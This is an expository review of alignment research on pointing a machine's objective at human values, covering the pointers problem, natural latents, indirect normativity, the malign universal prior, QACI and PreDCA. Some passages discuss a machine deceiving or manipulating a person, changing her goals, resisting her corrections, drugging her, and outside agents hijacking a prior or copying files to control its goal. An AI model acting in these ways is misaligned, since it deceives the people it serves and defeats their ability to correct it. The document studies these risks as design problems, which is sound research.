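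Some variables in a person's world model, such as trees, surely correspond to something in the world. Examining one tree tells us about other trees, so even an alien with very different ideas would have a reason to notice the pattern. Other variables, such as a perpetual motion machine, correspond to nothing.

### Ghosts and depression

Wentworth gives, as one example, a person who values the happiness of ghosts. In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Demski asks why this should matter, since if there are no ghosts then none are unhappy. Even if ghosts are important to the person, her present beliefs may already determine how she would carry on without them, and a machine could learn that.

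Demski therefore makes the case harder by making her ancestors' ghosts' happiness the woman's reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering her relatives. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she wouldn't know what to do, and she doesn't trust her own likely reaction. A machine could predict this reaction perfectly and still fail to identify what she would want after careful thought.

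In the comments, one reader objects that most of a real person's values don't depend on ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in ghosts would still protect her family. Another points out that people who light incense for the ghosts may also do it to fit in, or because they like incense. Both points are fair in the case of ghosts, and they suggest that a person can keep most of their values after one of their beliefs turns out to be false.

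Demski's other example, depression, is harder to dismiss. We talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes a person's symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people can only think of it as a single condition, while a machine models every link between the problems and has no variable for depression. The machine should be able to treat people better than they can treat themselves, but their goal of ending depression depends on a variable its model lacks. It shouldn't settle for persuading people that they are cured, or go back to their cruder model.

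Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski replies that there may be no good translation, and that the machine should then detect this instead of using the least bad one. Demski's alternative relies on people's beliefs about who understands depression. Someone might trust a psychiatrist with a prize-winning theory and effective new treatments more than she trusts herself to understand depression, and could come to trust a machine in the same way. The machine would then maximise her values using models that, by her own standards, track what she cares about.

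She must believe that the machine's estimates match the truth, because a machine whose objective was to match her own estimates could succeed by deceiving her. This requirement seems better than translation because it allows the machine to have more information than she does. But it depends on her trusting the right models, and it might be easier for a machine to gain her trust than to be trustworthy.

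In a review of Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy objects that the post leaves out learning. People don't have one fixed world model, and their values have to make sense under many hypotheses. Kosoy proposes that a person starts with a deliberately vague model and a reward function r over its states. Each detailed hypothesis comes with a map ι from its own states to the vague ones, so a detailed state s has value r(ι(s)).

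If the vague states are "well" and "depressed", for example, one hypothesis might determine them from a single hidden cause and another from a pattern of linked symptoms. The person can switch hypotheses without changing what she values. But the vague model itself never changes, so if it includes ghosts and has no state for their absence, something has to count as a ghost under every hypothesis.

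### Several problems with one name

Demski separates the mismatch between models from other problems that go by the same name. One is that nobody can evaluate a whole world, so someone has to define what a more thorough evaluation of a person's values would be. Another is that a person's choices are consistent with many utility functions. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that a preference for simple explanations doesn't fix this and can favour a utility function with the sign reversed.

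A third problem is how to write a compressed pointer, such as the goal of helping with someone's goals, which can be much shorter than a description of those goals. This brings back the hard problem of wireheading, because the machine may change that person's goals to make them easier to satisfy.

The machine could serve only the person's current values, so that it gains nothing by changing her later ones. But its objective will then change whenever her values do, and its plans will be as inconsistent over time as she is. If it instead serves the values she had when it was switched on, it stays consistent but may resist her later corrections.

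Demski also discusses a machine that, before it plans, removes from its model the causal paths by which it could manipulate a person. Demski thinks the idea came from Armstrong. Suppose the machine must not manipulate Sally, who is in a room with Ben. They hear the same messages and are equally easy to persuade. With those paths removed, the machine predicts that a message will persuade Ben and leave Sally unmoved, although both would react the same way. Its plans may then make no sense in the real world.

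### When another model must contain the same variable

The mismatch between models would matter less if any good model had to contain certain hidden variables. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents natural latents as a way to show this, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the central theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the observables X₁ and X₂. Alice explains them with a latent variable Λ_A and Bob with Λ_B. The theorem uses these conditions:

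- **Agreement on observables:** Alice and Bob give every pair of values of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
- **Mediation:** in each agent's model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given that agent's latent.
- **Redundancy:** either observable alone determines Alice's latent, so Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent is natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Given agreement and mediation, Alice can be sure that her latent Λ_A is a function of Bob's latent Λ_B, whichever latent he uses, if and only if Λ_A is natural.

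In a closed container of gas, any reasonably large region gives almost the same temperature reading, and the detailed states of distant regions are roughly independent once we know the temperature. Different small patches of a bicycle in a photograph also show the same colour, but that colour might not explain everything else the patches have in common.

To see why naturalness is enough, suppose the value of Λ_B is fixed. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But these are always equal, and a quantity that is independent of itself can't vary. Each value of Λ_B therefore allows only one value of Λ_A.

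To see why redundancy is necessary, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because once we know X₁, learning X₂ can't change what we know about it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. The theorem assumes that Alice's latent satisfies mediation, because otherwise she could choose a constant, which is a function of any latent but explains none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

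The theorem also allows for errors. If mediation fails by ε_med bits and redundancy by ε_red bits, Bob's latent determines Alice's to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the calculation with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, which is the median result. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

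The two batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second predicts it well unless the coin is nearly fair, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. This is because 1,000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the median is in doubt for only about 6% of the possible biases, those around 0.5, where it is uncertain by about one bit. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2·0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Keeping the redundancy errors for the two batches separate reduces this bound to 0.058, since the first batch's error is zero.

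### The price of noise

Exact natural latents are rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) considers two observers who see the same random bit. That bit is a natural latent. If there is a 1% chance that a fresh coin flip replaces the second observer's bit, the two observations still share 0.955 bits of information. But every combination of values is then possible, so the only variable both observers can determine with certainty is a constant.

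A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), calculates how close a latent can come to being natural when the observables are jointly normal. The adviser's scores A and B are an example, with a correlation of 0.8 and 0.74 bits of shared information. The simplest latent that fully explains their correlation contains 1.58 bits. Its redundancy error is 0.42 bits, which is how much one score can still tell us about the latent once we have seen the other. If we leave 0.05 bits of the correlation unexplained, the redundancy error falls to 0.26 bits. The two errors can't both be below about 0.16 bits, which is considerable compared with the 0.74 bits the scores share.

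This best shared variable is also the wrong one for the machine's objective. Its best estimate from the scores is proportional to A + B, which equals 3(M + L), so the estimate gives her liking for the client as much weight as her judgement of the plan's merit. M alone isn't natural, because both scores still depend on L once we know M. M and L together explain the scores, but the pair isn't natural either, because neither score alone determines both. Merit might be natural over other observables, such as two long reports in which she discusses only the plan, so the designer's choice of observables matters a great deal.

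For normal variables, the redundancy error of the latent that explains everything rises towards half a bit as the correlation approaches 1, and disappears only when the observables are identical. The same half bit appears with a biased die. A second run of rolls as long as the first halves the variance of the estimated bias, which adds half a bit of information about the bias however long the runs are. This error is less serious than it sounds because, with long runs, both observers know the bias very precisely and the missing half bit affects only the last digits of their estimates.

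These calculations allow a latent that is partly random given the observables, while Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires one that each observable determines at least approximately. They had offered $500 for a proof that whenever a natural latent of the partly random kind exists, so does a nearly as good one that meets the theorem's requirement. An early proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, contained an invalid step, and a new proof followed in August 2026. The result suggests that one could look for natural latents in data by searching for three variables such that any two are independent given the third, then computing what all three have in common.

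### Almost the same predictions

The theorem is much more sensitive to disagreement about observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample in which X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that X₂ is a copy of X₁, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the strings being unrelated. Bob has these probabilities the other way round. The whole string is a natural latent for Alice, and a constant is one for Bob, each with an error of roughly a billionth of a bit. About 50 bits of evidence would be enough to turn either agent's beliefs into the other's, yet their latents differ by a million bits.

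One commenter doubts that this is a defect, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists think about the brain. Alice and Bob also expect very different things in practice, so the example is less alarming than the small number makes it seem. The post describes other latents for the same pair of agents. These still differ by about a million bits, but the agents' beliefs about the strings given each value of the latent differ by only about 100 bits.

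Still, the theorem gives no guarantee for agents whose predictions only come close. The guarantee is most secure for parts of the world where the person already predicts as well as the machine, but people want a machine's help largely because it predicts some things better than they do.

### Using a natural latent as a pointer

Suppose a designer wants a room kept at 20 degrees and the machine's model describes the air as molecules. If temperature is natural over two regions of the room, any latent in the model that mediates between those regions determines the temperature, so the designer can define the objective as a function of that latent. If the machine later adopts a better theory of physics that makes the same predictions about the two regions, another such function will exist. The theorem doesn't provide the function, so someone still has to find it in a real network.

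Many things people value may not be natural latents. A secret killing, for example, may leave evidence in only one place, so no second observable reveals it. This is close to the case that motivated the pointers problem. The theorem neither guarantees nor rules out a counterpart to such a killing in the machine's model.

A successful translation can also produce the wrong objective. Suppose a woman believes that a ghost's visits cause knocking in two rooms at once, and the machine knows that the wind causes it. They agree about when the knocking will occur, the noise in either room reveals whether there is a "visit", and nothing else connects the two rooms. Her variable for visits is then natural, and the machine can translate it into its variable for the wind. If she wants the ghost to visit more often, the translated objective is to make the house draughtier. The wind plays the same role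 in predicting the knocking as the ghost does in her model, but more wind doesn't give her the visits she wanted.

Natural latents don't pick out a token process either. In the Twin Earth comparison, one learner films the original box and the other films its copy. Their models assign the same probabilities to what the cameras show, so if a variable for the box's setting is natural in one model, it translates perfectly into the other. The two variables concern different boxes, but the theorem compares only the models' probability distributions, which are identical.

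## Picking out one person by data about them

No two people have lived the same life, whereas two boxes built from the same drawings can produce the same four squares. A designer could collect a lot of data about the adviser, such as every question she has answered, her exact replies and scans of her brain. Perhaps only she would then fit the data, and "whatever produced these data" would refer to her.

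Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, built a complete objective on this idea. As the reference entry *Indirect normativity* explains, the term covers attempts to specify a machine's values indirectly, for instance as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano's version has four steps:

1. Record a large amount of data about a person, including what she perceived and how she responded.
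2. Apply a simplicity prior to the data. The programs that reproduce them, weighted by the prior, define a mathematical model of the person.
3. Place the model in an imaginary setting, where she has a very long time to think and a computer of enormous power.
4. Give the machine whatever goal she finally types into a terminal there.

The result is a definite mathematical object, although no real computer could compute it fully. The machine only has to reason about what the result probably is. It could guess at once that she wouldn't choose a goal that involved poisoning people, and it could improve its guesses by watching her or asking her questions. It gains nothing by influencing her, because the definition uses data from before the machine existed.

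Christiano didn't think this was an adequate solution, but he called it the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions wouldn't obviously end in disaster. Some of its problems are unrelated to reference. The person has to be capable enough to reach a good conclusion, and the machine might use vast resources estimating what she would conclude. She might also try to predict the machine while deciding what to tell it, which would give the machine some influence over its own goal. These problems matter only if the second step picks out the right person and yields a model that can answer new questions.

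### A universe and an address

One program that reproduces the adviser's data simulates her brain in detail. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections between its neurons, so even one bit for each would make the program 10¹⁴ bits long. Christiano pointed out in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) that a much shorter program might exist. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, a program can simulate all of it from the beginning and read off the data at the right place and time. The prior does not depend on running time, so simulating billions of years of history does not make the program less probable.

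The address makes the program only slightly longer. Picking out one place among 10⁶⁰ takes log₂(10⁶⁰), or about 199 bits. The program also needs a rule for turning the particles at that address into the letters she typed. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, expects any such rule to be very complicated. If history includes chance events, the program needs more bits to specify the ones that led to her. But even if all this took a million bits, the program would be a hundred million times shorter than the one that lists her brain's connections.

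As a pointer, this program succeeds. Its address leads to the actual adviser and not to a copy of her, provided the data occur in only one place. (If two boxes have both displayed 0, 1, 4 and 9, two addresses of similar length fit the list, and the prior divides its weight between them.)

The program fails as a model for the third step because it only replays a fixed history, so nobody can enter 12 into the box. It may predict what she will type tomorrow, but it can't be given a question that she never receives.

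The designer could require programs to take a question as input. A program could still ignore the question and replay her recorded answers in order, which would fit the data perfectly. To prevent this, the designer has to specify how a new question replaces the old one in the simulated world.

### Agents that produce the data on purpose

*Hazards for formal specifications* also considers agents that interfere with the specification. An agent with far greater resources than the adviser could simulate her, control what she experiences and so determine the results of the experiment without her noticing. An agent that knows others will use its behaviour to define something may also change that behaviour to suit itself. Christiano thought that a different measure of complexity might remove some of these hazards, but saw no ready solution to all of them.

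This worry grew into the argument that the universal prior, the simplicity prior of Solomonoff induction, is malign. In Xu's version, the question is which program best predicts what a person will type next. The candidates include simulations of the person and her surroundings, of the whole Earth, and of our whole universe. Another candidate simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and outputs whatever they choose.

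Such a program can be short. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to a few rules and can form very elaborate patterns. Xu estimates that the rules, a starting pattern from which intelligent life might evolve and a way to read off the output would together take about 16 bytes, or more cautiously 10 to 1,000 bytes. The observations behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes, so any program that fits them has to be far longer than 1,000 bytes.

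The inhabitants of this other universe might work out that some of its cells form the output of a program, and that people elsewhere base decisions on a prior that includes this program. They could use those cells to send accurate predictions until an important decision comes up, and then send whatever serves their own aims. The inhabitants decide on this betrayal themselves, so it doesn't have to be written into the program and adds nothing to its length.

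Their program may also have an advantage over an honest one. The honest program has to specify an address among all the places in our universe, most of which contain no one. The inhabitants only care about places where someone is using the prior for an important decision, so their program only has to choose among those. If there are 10²⁰ of them among the 10⁶⁰ places, this takes about 66 bits, 133 fewer than the 199 the honest program needs. Both programs also have to single out our physical laws, so this comparison omits those bits. If the other universe takes 16 bytes (128 bits) to specify, its program is 5 bits shorter and gets 32 times the weight. If it takes 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), its program is thousands of bits longer and gets negligible weight by comparison.

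Nobody knows the real figures. Xu guesses that the inhabitants could ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, because the others use a version of the prior that gives the inhabitants little weight. Xu also guesses that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important to them. Together these guesses amount to 30 to 40 bits. A reader of the post complains that the whole argument depends on such counts, yet neither the post nor the objections it discusses compare the number of universes full of schemers with the number of decisions worth influencing.

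### Replies to the malign-prior argument

One reply is that intruders can't keep misleading the predictor, because Solomonoff induction eventually predicts about as well as the best program in any world that a computer could simulate. Intruders lose their weight if they keep sending false predictions, and they have no influence if they keep sending true ones. But the guarantee doesn't hold if the world depends on the predictor's own output, as it does when a machine acts on its predictions. Intruders can also wait for a decision that nobody will ever get feedback on before misleading the predictor. Christiano's definition depends entirely on a decision of this kind, because no observation will ever reveal what the adviser would have concluded in the imaginary setting.

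*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) objects that the inhabitants couldn't do what the argument requires. They live inside a computer program, and no program can calculate the universal prior, so they can't simulate anyone who does. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but a practical method would presumably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe until life evolves is extremely slow. A simulation of those people would also have to include a copy of the inhabitants' own universe, since that universe is one of the programs the method covers. The copy would run slower than the original, so by the time it reached the moment when the inhabitants exert their influence, that moment would already be in their past.

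A commenter replies that influence doesn't require a full simulation. An expert who is one of ten advisers to a government can guess how it will weigh their advice, and exploit this, without simulating it. The post's author answers that small approximation errors sometimes change a system's whole behaviour. For example, a thin layer of air next to a wing strongly affects the forces on it, and a theory that leaves out the layer gets those forces badly wrong.

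The objection about computability is reasonable when people have to calculate a prediction. It has less force against indirect normativity, where the designer only mentions the universal prior in a definition and the machine reasons about it as a mathematician reasons about an infinite sum. People in an ordinary computable universe can reason about the prior this way, and the inhabitants of another such universe can reason about those people in turn.

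*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), by a former sceptic who now takes the argument more seriously, notes that Solomonoff induction does not start by assuming that something inside the universe is doing the predicting. Under its prior, the observations could come from the inside of a star. It is therefore surprising that they come from a robot on an inhabited planet, and the hypothesis that somebody simulated this because a decision was about to happen here explains why they do.

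The post also lists what the other universe would need. It must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there fairly early, because pointing to a very late time takes more bits. The inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and care about influencing universes they can never visit. The hypothesis also has to specify when they will intervene. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so if no intervention occurs, the predictor should eventually assign a low probability to one, though perhaps not for many years. The author guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

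Designers could also change the prior. A speed prior penalises long running times, including those of programs that have to wait for life to evolve. Or designers could use precise historical data, such as a long record of the weather, to choose the programming language in which program length is measured. Intruders would then have to simulate that history to know which version of the prior to target. Neither change is certain to work, because a fast program might still search for and run a harmful one, and some universes may have enough computing power to simulate the history.

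The replies make it doubtful that intruders would dominate everyday predictions. They are less reassuring about a single definition that would permanently set a powerful machine's goal, because nobody could correct it with feedback and the stakes would give intruders the strongest reason to try to influence it. Xu makes the same point about a desperate attempt to extract a goal for the whole future from the Solomonoff prior, and expects that the goal would probably belong to some simulated universe.

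### A question file that could have been different

In 2023, Leake and Persson, of the research organisation Orthogonal, published a mathematical formalisation of QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval). QACI identifies a person, the adviser, by a computer file that she once read. Before the machine starts pursuing any goal, someone stores a long random file, called the question, on the adviser's computer. She considers it for a day and then saves a file containing her answer. The machine's goal depends on what she would have written if the question file had contained something else.

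This is a counterfactual about one person on one day, and even unlimited experiments can fail to settle such counterfactuals. QACI deals with this by considering many hypotheses about the physics of the whole world. Each hypothesis supplies a mechanism, so the machine can change the file in a simulated world and simulate what follows. If the physics involves chance, the result is a probability for each answer.

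The machine has to find the file before it can change it. It considers pairs of programs, f and g. Program f splits the complete state of the world at one moment into the contents of the file and everything else. Program g combines a file's contents with everything else into a world-state. A pair qualifies if f extracts the real question file from the real world and if, whenever g inserts a different file of the same length, f returns that file and everything else unchanged.

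Many pairs qualify, so each gets a weight based on these features:

- **Simplicity:** a simplicity prior counts against pairs that find the file only through some contrived code.
- **Running time:** the weight is inversely proportional to the number of steps the programs take, which counts against pairs that do a lot of computing of their own, such as simulating another world.
- **Shared past:** a pair gets more weight if the altered world could easily have developed from the same past as the real one, which counts against pairs that change more than the file.

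The "everything else" can be any size without penalty. The machine can also reuse information between searches. Once it has used bits to describe how to read a particular laptop's memory, it only needs to add a date and a position in memory to find another file there.

### A world of four bits

Suppose the state of the whole world is four bits, currently 1001. The first two bits are the question file, 10, and the last two are the adviser's state of mind, 01. She answers by comparing each bit of the file with the matching bit of her state and writing 1 where they differ, so her real answer is 11. We want to know what she would have answered if the file had been 11.

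A moment earlier, the world was 0001. Two coin tosses then set the bits of the file, while each bit of her state had a 90% chance of staying the same. The probability of getting 1001 was therefore 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.9, or about 0.20.

The plain pair of programs treats the first two bits as the file and the last two as everything else. When g inserts 11, the world becomes 1101. A rival pair does the same, but flips both of the last two bits whenever the file isn't 10, so inserting 11 turns the world into 1110. When its f reads this state, it flips the last two bits back and still returns 01 for everything else, so the rival passes the test too.

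The shared-past score for an altered world is the probability of reaching it from 0001 multiplied by the probability of reaching the real world from 0001. The score is about 0.041 for 1101 and about 0.0005 for 1110. Averaging over all four possible files gives the scores in the table. The running times and the simplicity weights are assumptions.

| | Plain pair | Flipping pair |
|---|---|---|
| World after inserting 11 | 1101 | 1110 |
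| Adviser's state of mind | 01 | 10 |
| Her answer | 10 | 01 |
| Average shared-past score | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Running time in steps | 8 | 10 |
| Simplicity weight | 1 | 1/32 |
| Combined weight | 0.0051 | 0.00003 |

The plain pair has about 154 times the weight of the competing pair, so the machine should expect the answer to be 10. The flipping pair gives the wrong answer because it changes the adviser along with the question.

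A simpler rival is harder to exclude. The first and third bits of 1001 are also 10, so a pair of programs could treat those bits as the file. Replacing them with 11 would give 1011, which changes the adviser's state to 11. This pair is about as short and as fast as the plain one, and its average shared-past score is more than half as high. Of the 12 ordered ways to pick two of the four bits, 4 give 10. A long random file should prevent most such accidental matches, since any particular set of wrong places would match a random 1,000-bit file with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

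### Finding the right moment and the right answer

An attacker could later copy even a long file to another computer and arrange for the altered versions to lead to answers of the attacker's choosing. For each pair of programs, QACI therefore keeps only the world-state closest in time among those where the pair finds the file.

QACI also uses two large collections of data about the machine's surroundings, one made before the question file and the other made after it but before the machine starts. The machine has to locate both in the simulated world, and the question file has to come before the second collection. This places the file in a particular period of history and excludes copies the machine might make later.

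Finding the answer is harder, because the machine doesn't know what to look for. Suppose it checks whether the adviser would have given a particular 20-bit answer. A terabyte of random data contains any given 20-bit string about 7.6 million times, so finding the string doesn't show that the adviser gave that answer. QACI therefore requires each answer to begin with a signature, a long string calculated from both the answer and the question. With a 100-bit signature, the expected number of chance matches in the same data falls to about 6 × 10⁻²⁴. An old answer to another question doesn't count either, because it has the wrong signature.

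Without these signatures, the machine would find every possible answer somewhere. The signatures also have to be slow to calculate, or the programs f and g might produce a signed answer without any adviser. Leake and Persson hope to find a formal way to check that neither these programs nor the machine calculates the signatures, but they don't have one yet.

In the altered world, the question file contains a request such as "return a good scoring of actions". The machine treats the adviser's answer as a mathematical formula that gives each of the machine's possible actions a score from 0 to 1. The formula may use QACI to ask her more questions, so she doesn't have to solve everything in a day. She could spend the day writing notes for another version of herself, who would start with those notes and pass on better ones.

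*Humans Consulting HCH* describes a similar arrangement, in which a person answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates her answering questions with the same help. It calls this arrangement the best precise model so far of a person's "enlightened judgment", though a pretty problematic one.

Finally, the machine combines the scores from all the hypotheses about physics and the location of the files, and takes an action it expects to score highly. Leake and Persson suggest either averaging the scores or using a bargaining rule that would make it harder for some scoring functions to gain influence by threatening others, but they leave the choice open.

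### Weights without a proof

QACI improves on the universe-plus-address program because it specifies where the new question goes. But Leake and Persson give only definitions, and no theorem shows that the real file and the real adviser would get most of the weight.

Choosing the closest moment gives limited protection, because it discards later copies only for the same pair of programs, and a copy stored elsewhere can have its own pair. In Leake and Persson's sketch of physics, the weight of a future state falls roughly with the square of the number of steps needed to reach it. An attacker's copy that appears after twice as many steps as the real file therefore has about a quarter of the weight, a disadvantage of only two bits. The copy still outweighs the real file if the programs that find it are simple enough to get eight times the weight of those that find the real file. The two data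 collections should exclude many such copies, but an attacker who controls a whole simulation could reproduce the collections too.

The penalty for running time has a similar gap, since it applies to f and g but not to the physics. A hypothesis may describe another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and the penalty then covers only the extra work of reading the file from their computers. If they store the file where a simple program can find it, the extra penalty is small. Leake and Persson are aware of hijacked simulations. They considered having the adviser's answer assign values to outcomes instead of scores to actions, so that the machine might disregard worlds where it is in such a simulation and can't affect much, but they couldn't see whether or how this would help.

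A commenter on Xu's post suggests a more general remedy, in which an agent weighs its actions by their consequences in many possible worlds without first inferring which world its experiences come from. Intruders would then gain little by reproducing those experiences. But the commenter warns that the weakness seems to return if the agent's values depend on Solomonoff induction from its experiences, for example because it has to learn about a human. QACI similarly finds the adviser by looking for simple hypotheses that contain certain data, though it doesn't use Solomonoff induction in exactly this form.

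## Picking out the user as a cause of the machine

QACI finds the adviser through a file she once read, so an attacker who can reproduce the right data may take her place. Vanessa Kosoy's 2022 proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), instead finds the user through the user's part in the machine's history. It relies on the fact that the people who made a machine could have chosen not to. The machine looks for agents who had this choice, works out which are human, and pursues what those people value.

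The machine therefore needs a way to find agents, including itself, in a world described by physics. Kosoy uses a framework called infra-Bayesian physicalism for this.

### Which programs the world is running

An ordinary learner's hypotheses predict its own observations. The laws of physics describe particles, not pixels, so each hypothesis also needs bridge rules that translate the state of the world into what the learner's camera will show. Kosoy explains one drawback in episode 14 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2022). If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black. For a learner that predicts pixels, "physics works as usual until all the pixels go black, and then it changes" is hardly more complicated than "physics works as usual". A physicist would dismiss the first hypothesis, because nothing in physics singles out that camera.

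*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) describes hypotheses that cover the state of the physical world, the outputs of programs, and how the two are connected, without taking anyone's point of view. For example, a hypothesis may specify that a screen shows whatever a certain program outputs, but not what that output is. It leaves the output open by using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. To suppose that the output is 0, the machine keeps only the distributions that rule out any other output.

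The test for whether a program is running compares two such suppositions. If the world would look different depending on the program's output, the world is running the program. Suppose a faulty screen shows 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1 when the program outputs 0, and the reverse when it outputs 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the program is running with probability at least 0.8.

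The test works only if the machine is uncertain about the program's output. If the machine is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, it has no second case to compare, and the test counts the program for 2 + 2 as running everywhere. The test can show that a program is running, but it can't rule one out, because some detail of the world too small for the machine to have detected might depend on the program.

A machine that has access to its own source code can use the test to find itself. In Kosoy's example, a machine checks whether a hypothesis predicts that the machine will see a red room. It compares the case where its program, given a red room as input, raises its left hand with the case where the program raises its right. If the world would look different in the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the machine will see a red room.

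This framework doesn't represent how many copies of a program are running. Kosoy asks Filan to imagine two servers running the same program in different rooms, then side by side, and then a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. There is no obvious point at which two copies become one, so Kosoy concludes that a program either runs or doesn't. Two boxes built from the same drawings and given the same inputs would count as one program. PreDCA uses a particular person's place in history to find the user, but it finds a program that could in principle run elsewhere too. This suits an objective about what she would want, but not one about keeping a particular body healthy.

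### Who could have prevented the machine

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for every history of observations. Let G be the machine and H another agent that exists according to some hypothesis. H is a precursor of G if H could have followed some policy under which G's program would not have run.

Suppose a programmer can press a button to start a machine that displays its program's output on a screen. A bystander in the same room can water a plant, and a client can type a question the next day. To find the precursors, we change one person's policy at a time and test whether the program still runs.

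| Change of policy | What the screen shows | Does the program run? | Precursor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer leaves the button alone | Nothing, whatever the program's output is | No | Yes |
| The bystander doesn't water the plant | The program's output | Yes | No |
| The client types nothing | The program's output | Yes | No |

The blank screen removes only the evidence that the program is running, so under the definition, a program that the test can't detect must count as absent.

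The client isn't a precursor even if she uses the machine every day for years. She would be one if she had ordered the machine and could have cancelled the order. The bystander would be one if he could have unplugged the machine before the programmer pressed the button, even if this never occurred to him, because the definition only requires that such a policy exist. The programmer's parents and many of their ancestors presumably qualify too. The definition therefore excludes later users and anything the machine creates, but it includes too many people to identify the user alone.

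### When the machine already knows its history

Kosoy noticed that the definition fails to detect the clearest case of a precursor. If a hypothesis implies that the programmer pressed the button, none of its distributions has him leaving the button alone. When the machine supposes that he left it alone, no distributions remain, so the definition cannot determine whether the machine would exist in that case.

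A hypothesis that leaves the user's choice open avoids this but is hard to plan with. A machine in this framework scores a plan by its worst expected result across the set of distributions. Here the worst case may be that nobody started the machine, and no plan can improve on that.

To repair this, Kosoy also applies the test to coarser versions of the hypothesis, which allow everything the original allows and more. Kosoy wants versions that don't take much longer to describe than the original. In a later variant, the machine takes together all the coarser versions in its simplicity prior, supposes that the programmer followed the other policy, and rescales the weights of what remains.

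The result depends on which coarser versions get the most weight. One version is "the machine runs if and only if he pressed the button", and another is "the machine runs, and he may or may not have pressed the button". If he hadn't pressed the button, the machine wouldn't have run under the first version but would have under the second, so he is a precursor only under the first. The first should be simpler if the general laws in the hypothesis already explain what buttons do, because the second then needs an exception for this button. But the history is consistent with both versions, so we can't use it to choose between them, just as we couldn't tell from the adviser's past answers how she would have answered a differently worded question.

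Kosoy also suggested that the problem might rarely matter, because a hypothesis that fixes exactly what a person did would have to be very complicated.

### The nearest precursor

To find the user among the precursors, Kosoy measures how closely each one interacts with the machine. The machine calculates the mutual information between a hypothetical random action it takes at some moment and what another agent observes. Because the action is random, any mutual information must come from the action's effects, not from a common cause. The same calculation in the other direction measures how much the agent's actions affect what the machine observes.

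Suppose the machine displays a random bit. The programmer, sitting at the screen, reads it correctly 99% of the time and so receives 0.92 bits of information. A bystander across the room reads it correctly 75% of the time and receives 0.19 bits. The programmer's reply reaches the machine two seconds later. A manager who reads the machine's log in the evening and sends comments the next morning also forms a loop with the machine, but it takes most of a day.

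To a first approximation, the user is the precursor with the shortest communication loop that starts when the machine is switched on. Communication is better from the machine to the user than in the other direction, because she can read every character it displays but its sensors can't pick up every signal in her nerves. Kosoy therefore suggests setting a time limit that only the user should be able to meet, and choosing the agent who exchanges the most information with the machine within that limit.

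A signal usually carries more information about its near causes than its distant ones, so statistical theories of reference tend to imply that a thought prompted by seeing a dog refers to the retina instead of the dog. Similarly, the programmer's keyboard and fingers are nearer to the machine than his judgement is. PreDCA avoids choosing them by considering only programs that count as agents, which it identifies by how well they pursue some fairly simple goal. The method depends on how good the measure of agency is, and it could fail if the programmer typed through another AI system, which might also count as an agent.

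Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives a simpler version, in which the machine starts up in a room with its user. She sees everything it displays, and it watches her through a camera. No other agent should interact with the machine this closely so early in its history. The machine discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one. The room matters because if a colleague reads the screen over her shoulder and also passes the threshold for being a user, the true hypothesis contains two users. The machine will then discard it and plan using false hypotheses.

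### Why altering the user gains nothing

The same causal test shows when the machine first influences the user. The machine follows only the values she had before that moment, so changing her later doesn't change its objective. A rigid reference to the adviser removed the gain from replacing her, but not from drugging her. Under PreDCA, the machine would evaluate the drugging by the values she had before the machine was switched on, under which being drugged is presumably bad.

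Even if the machine looks only at the past, it can work out what the user's program would do in new situations, provided it identifies which program she was running. But many programs fit her past behaviour, and Kosoy expects to choose among them partly by simplicity. The extrapolation gap remains to the extent that the choice depends on simplicity.

The machine still has to learn about the past from present evidence, such as photographs and other people's memories. It gains nothing by forging this evidence, since it would know it was forged. But somebody else could forge or destroy it. Defenders reply that such interference leaves traces, and that a machine capable enough to be dangerous could reconstruct what happened. This is plausible for a forged letter but less so for a fire that destroys almost everything a person left behind.

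### Objections to the test and to the search for the user

One objection is that the test doesn't find running programs. Suppose one program outputs 1 if a set of axioms contains a contradiction, and another outputs 1 if the set doesn't. A computer runs only the first program and displays the result. If the second program's output were different, the first program's output would be too, and so would the display. The test therefore counts both programs as running. Kosoy accepts that the test finds the outputs the world contains information about, which is not quite the same as finding running programs.

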